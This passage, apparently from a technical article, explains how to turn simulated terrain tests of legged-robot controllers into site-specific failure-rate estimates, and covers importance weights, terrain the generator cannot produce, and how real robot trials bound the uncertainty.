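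The paired runs show why the weights are necessary. In 681 of about 120,000 runs, the original controller failed and the final system succeeded, so the original's raw failure rate was at least 0.57%, 16 times its weighted rate of 0.036%. The final system is better overall, but in another 335 runs it failed on terrain that the original crossed.

A weakness of the experiment is that it uses the same risk model to choose the training terrain, decide when to switch controllers and choose the test terrain. If the model gives a dangerous bump a low score, the specialist gets little practice on it, the switch may come too late, and the test rarely includes it. The 1% of choices made evenly prevents a bias that would persist however long the test ran, but the estimate may still be too low in a test of limited length.

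### Which ground does the rate describe?

The rates from the Go2 experiment apply to an artificial world where each of the 10,000 bumps is equally likely at every step. Real buildings and forests are not like this, and He and colleagues note that a set of candidates need not match the conditions where a robot will work. All their Go2 results come from simulation, since the physical robot in their study was an arm.

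For a real place, any error in the survey of the ground carries over to the estimated failure rate. In the example with bad ground, the rate is 0.5% if bad ground makes up 1% of the site and 1.5% if it makes up 3%. If surveyors find three bad stretches among 300, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the failure rate between about 0.1% and 1.4%. More simulated runs can't narrow that range.

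A tester who has recorded the test probabilities can reuse the same runs for several sites by changing *p*(*x*). For example, the runs would have different weights for a warehouse and a construction site, which would give different failure rates. This works only if the test included enough of the ground that is common at each site.

Most searches don't provide the probabilities needed to convert a fall rate on the terrain they find into a failure rate at a site. CMA-MAE, which produced the Cassie archive, constantly changes how it proposes terrain and keeps only one terrain per cell. The 25.7% fall rate on terrain from that archive therefore can't be converted into a failure rate, even if we know exactly how common each terrain is at the site.

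### Ground the generator never proposes

Weighting can't correct for terrain that has no chance of appearing in the test. Suppose 0.2% of the ground at the example site is also hollow stairs, which a heightfield can't represent, and the robot always falls on them. The true failure rate is 0.7%, but the weighted estimate stays at 0.5%, with no sign of the missing falls in the test results.

A tester can at least bound the error by measuring how much of the real ground the generator leaves out. If it leaves out 2% and the estimated failure rate on the rest is 0.5%, the total failure rate lies between about 0.5% and 2.5%. For a robot that crosses thousands of stretches a day, that range may be too wide to be useful, and the better solution is a generator that can produce the missing ground.

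Terrain that the generator can produce but rarely does is easier to handle. The tester can draw half of the test terrain as it occurs at the site and half from a version of the search with known sampling probabilities. Every terrain then appears in the test at least half as often as at the site, so no weight can exceed 2. This keeps a single unexpected fall from dominating the estimate, but rare falls on terrain the search seldom produces still take many runs to find.

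### Adding real trials

Even a perfectly weighted estimate is only the failure rate of the simulated robot. A tester could correct it by measuring how often the real robot falls on each kind of ground. Suppose the real robot falls in 6 of 20 attempts on physical copies of the bad ground and in none of 20 on ordinary ground. The bad ground then contributes 1% × 30% = 0.3% to the failure rate, less than the 0.5% in simulation.

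The larger uncertainty is on ordinary ground, which makes up 99% of the site. Twenty attempts without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to about 14%. The robot would have to cross about 600 stretches without falling for us to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate there is below 0.5%. A few days of trials on built terrain are therefore enough to confirm a fault but not to show that failures are rare.

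A company that already operates robots could take those crossings from its logs. It could also scan every place where a robot fell and run the same controller there in simulation. If the simulated robot keeps crossing the scanned terrain safely, the simulator leaves out something that made the real robot fall, such as a loose surface or a slow motor. A search in that simulator would probably miss similar places.
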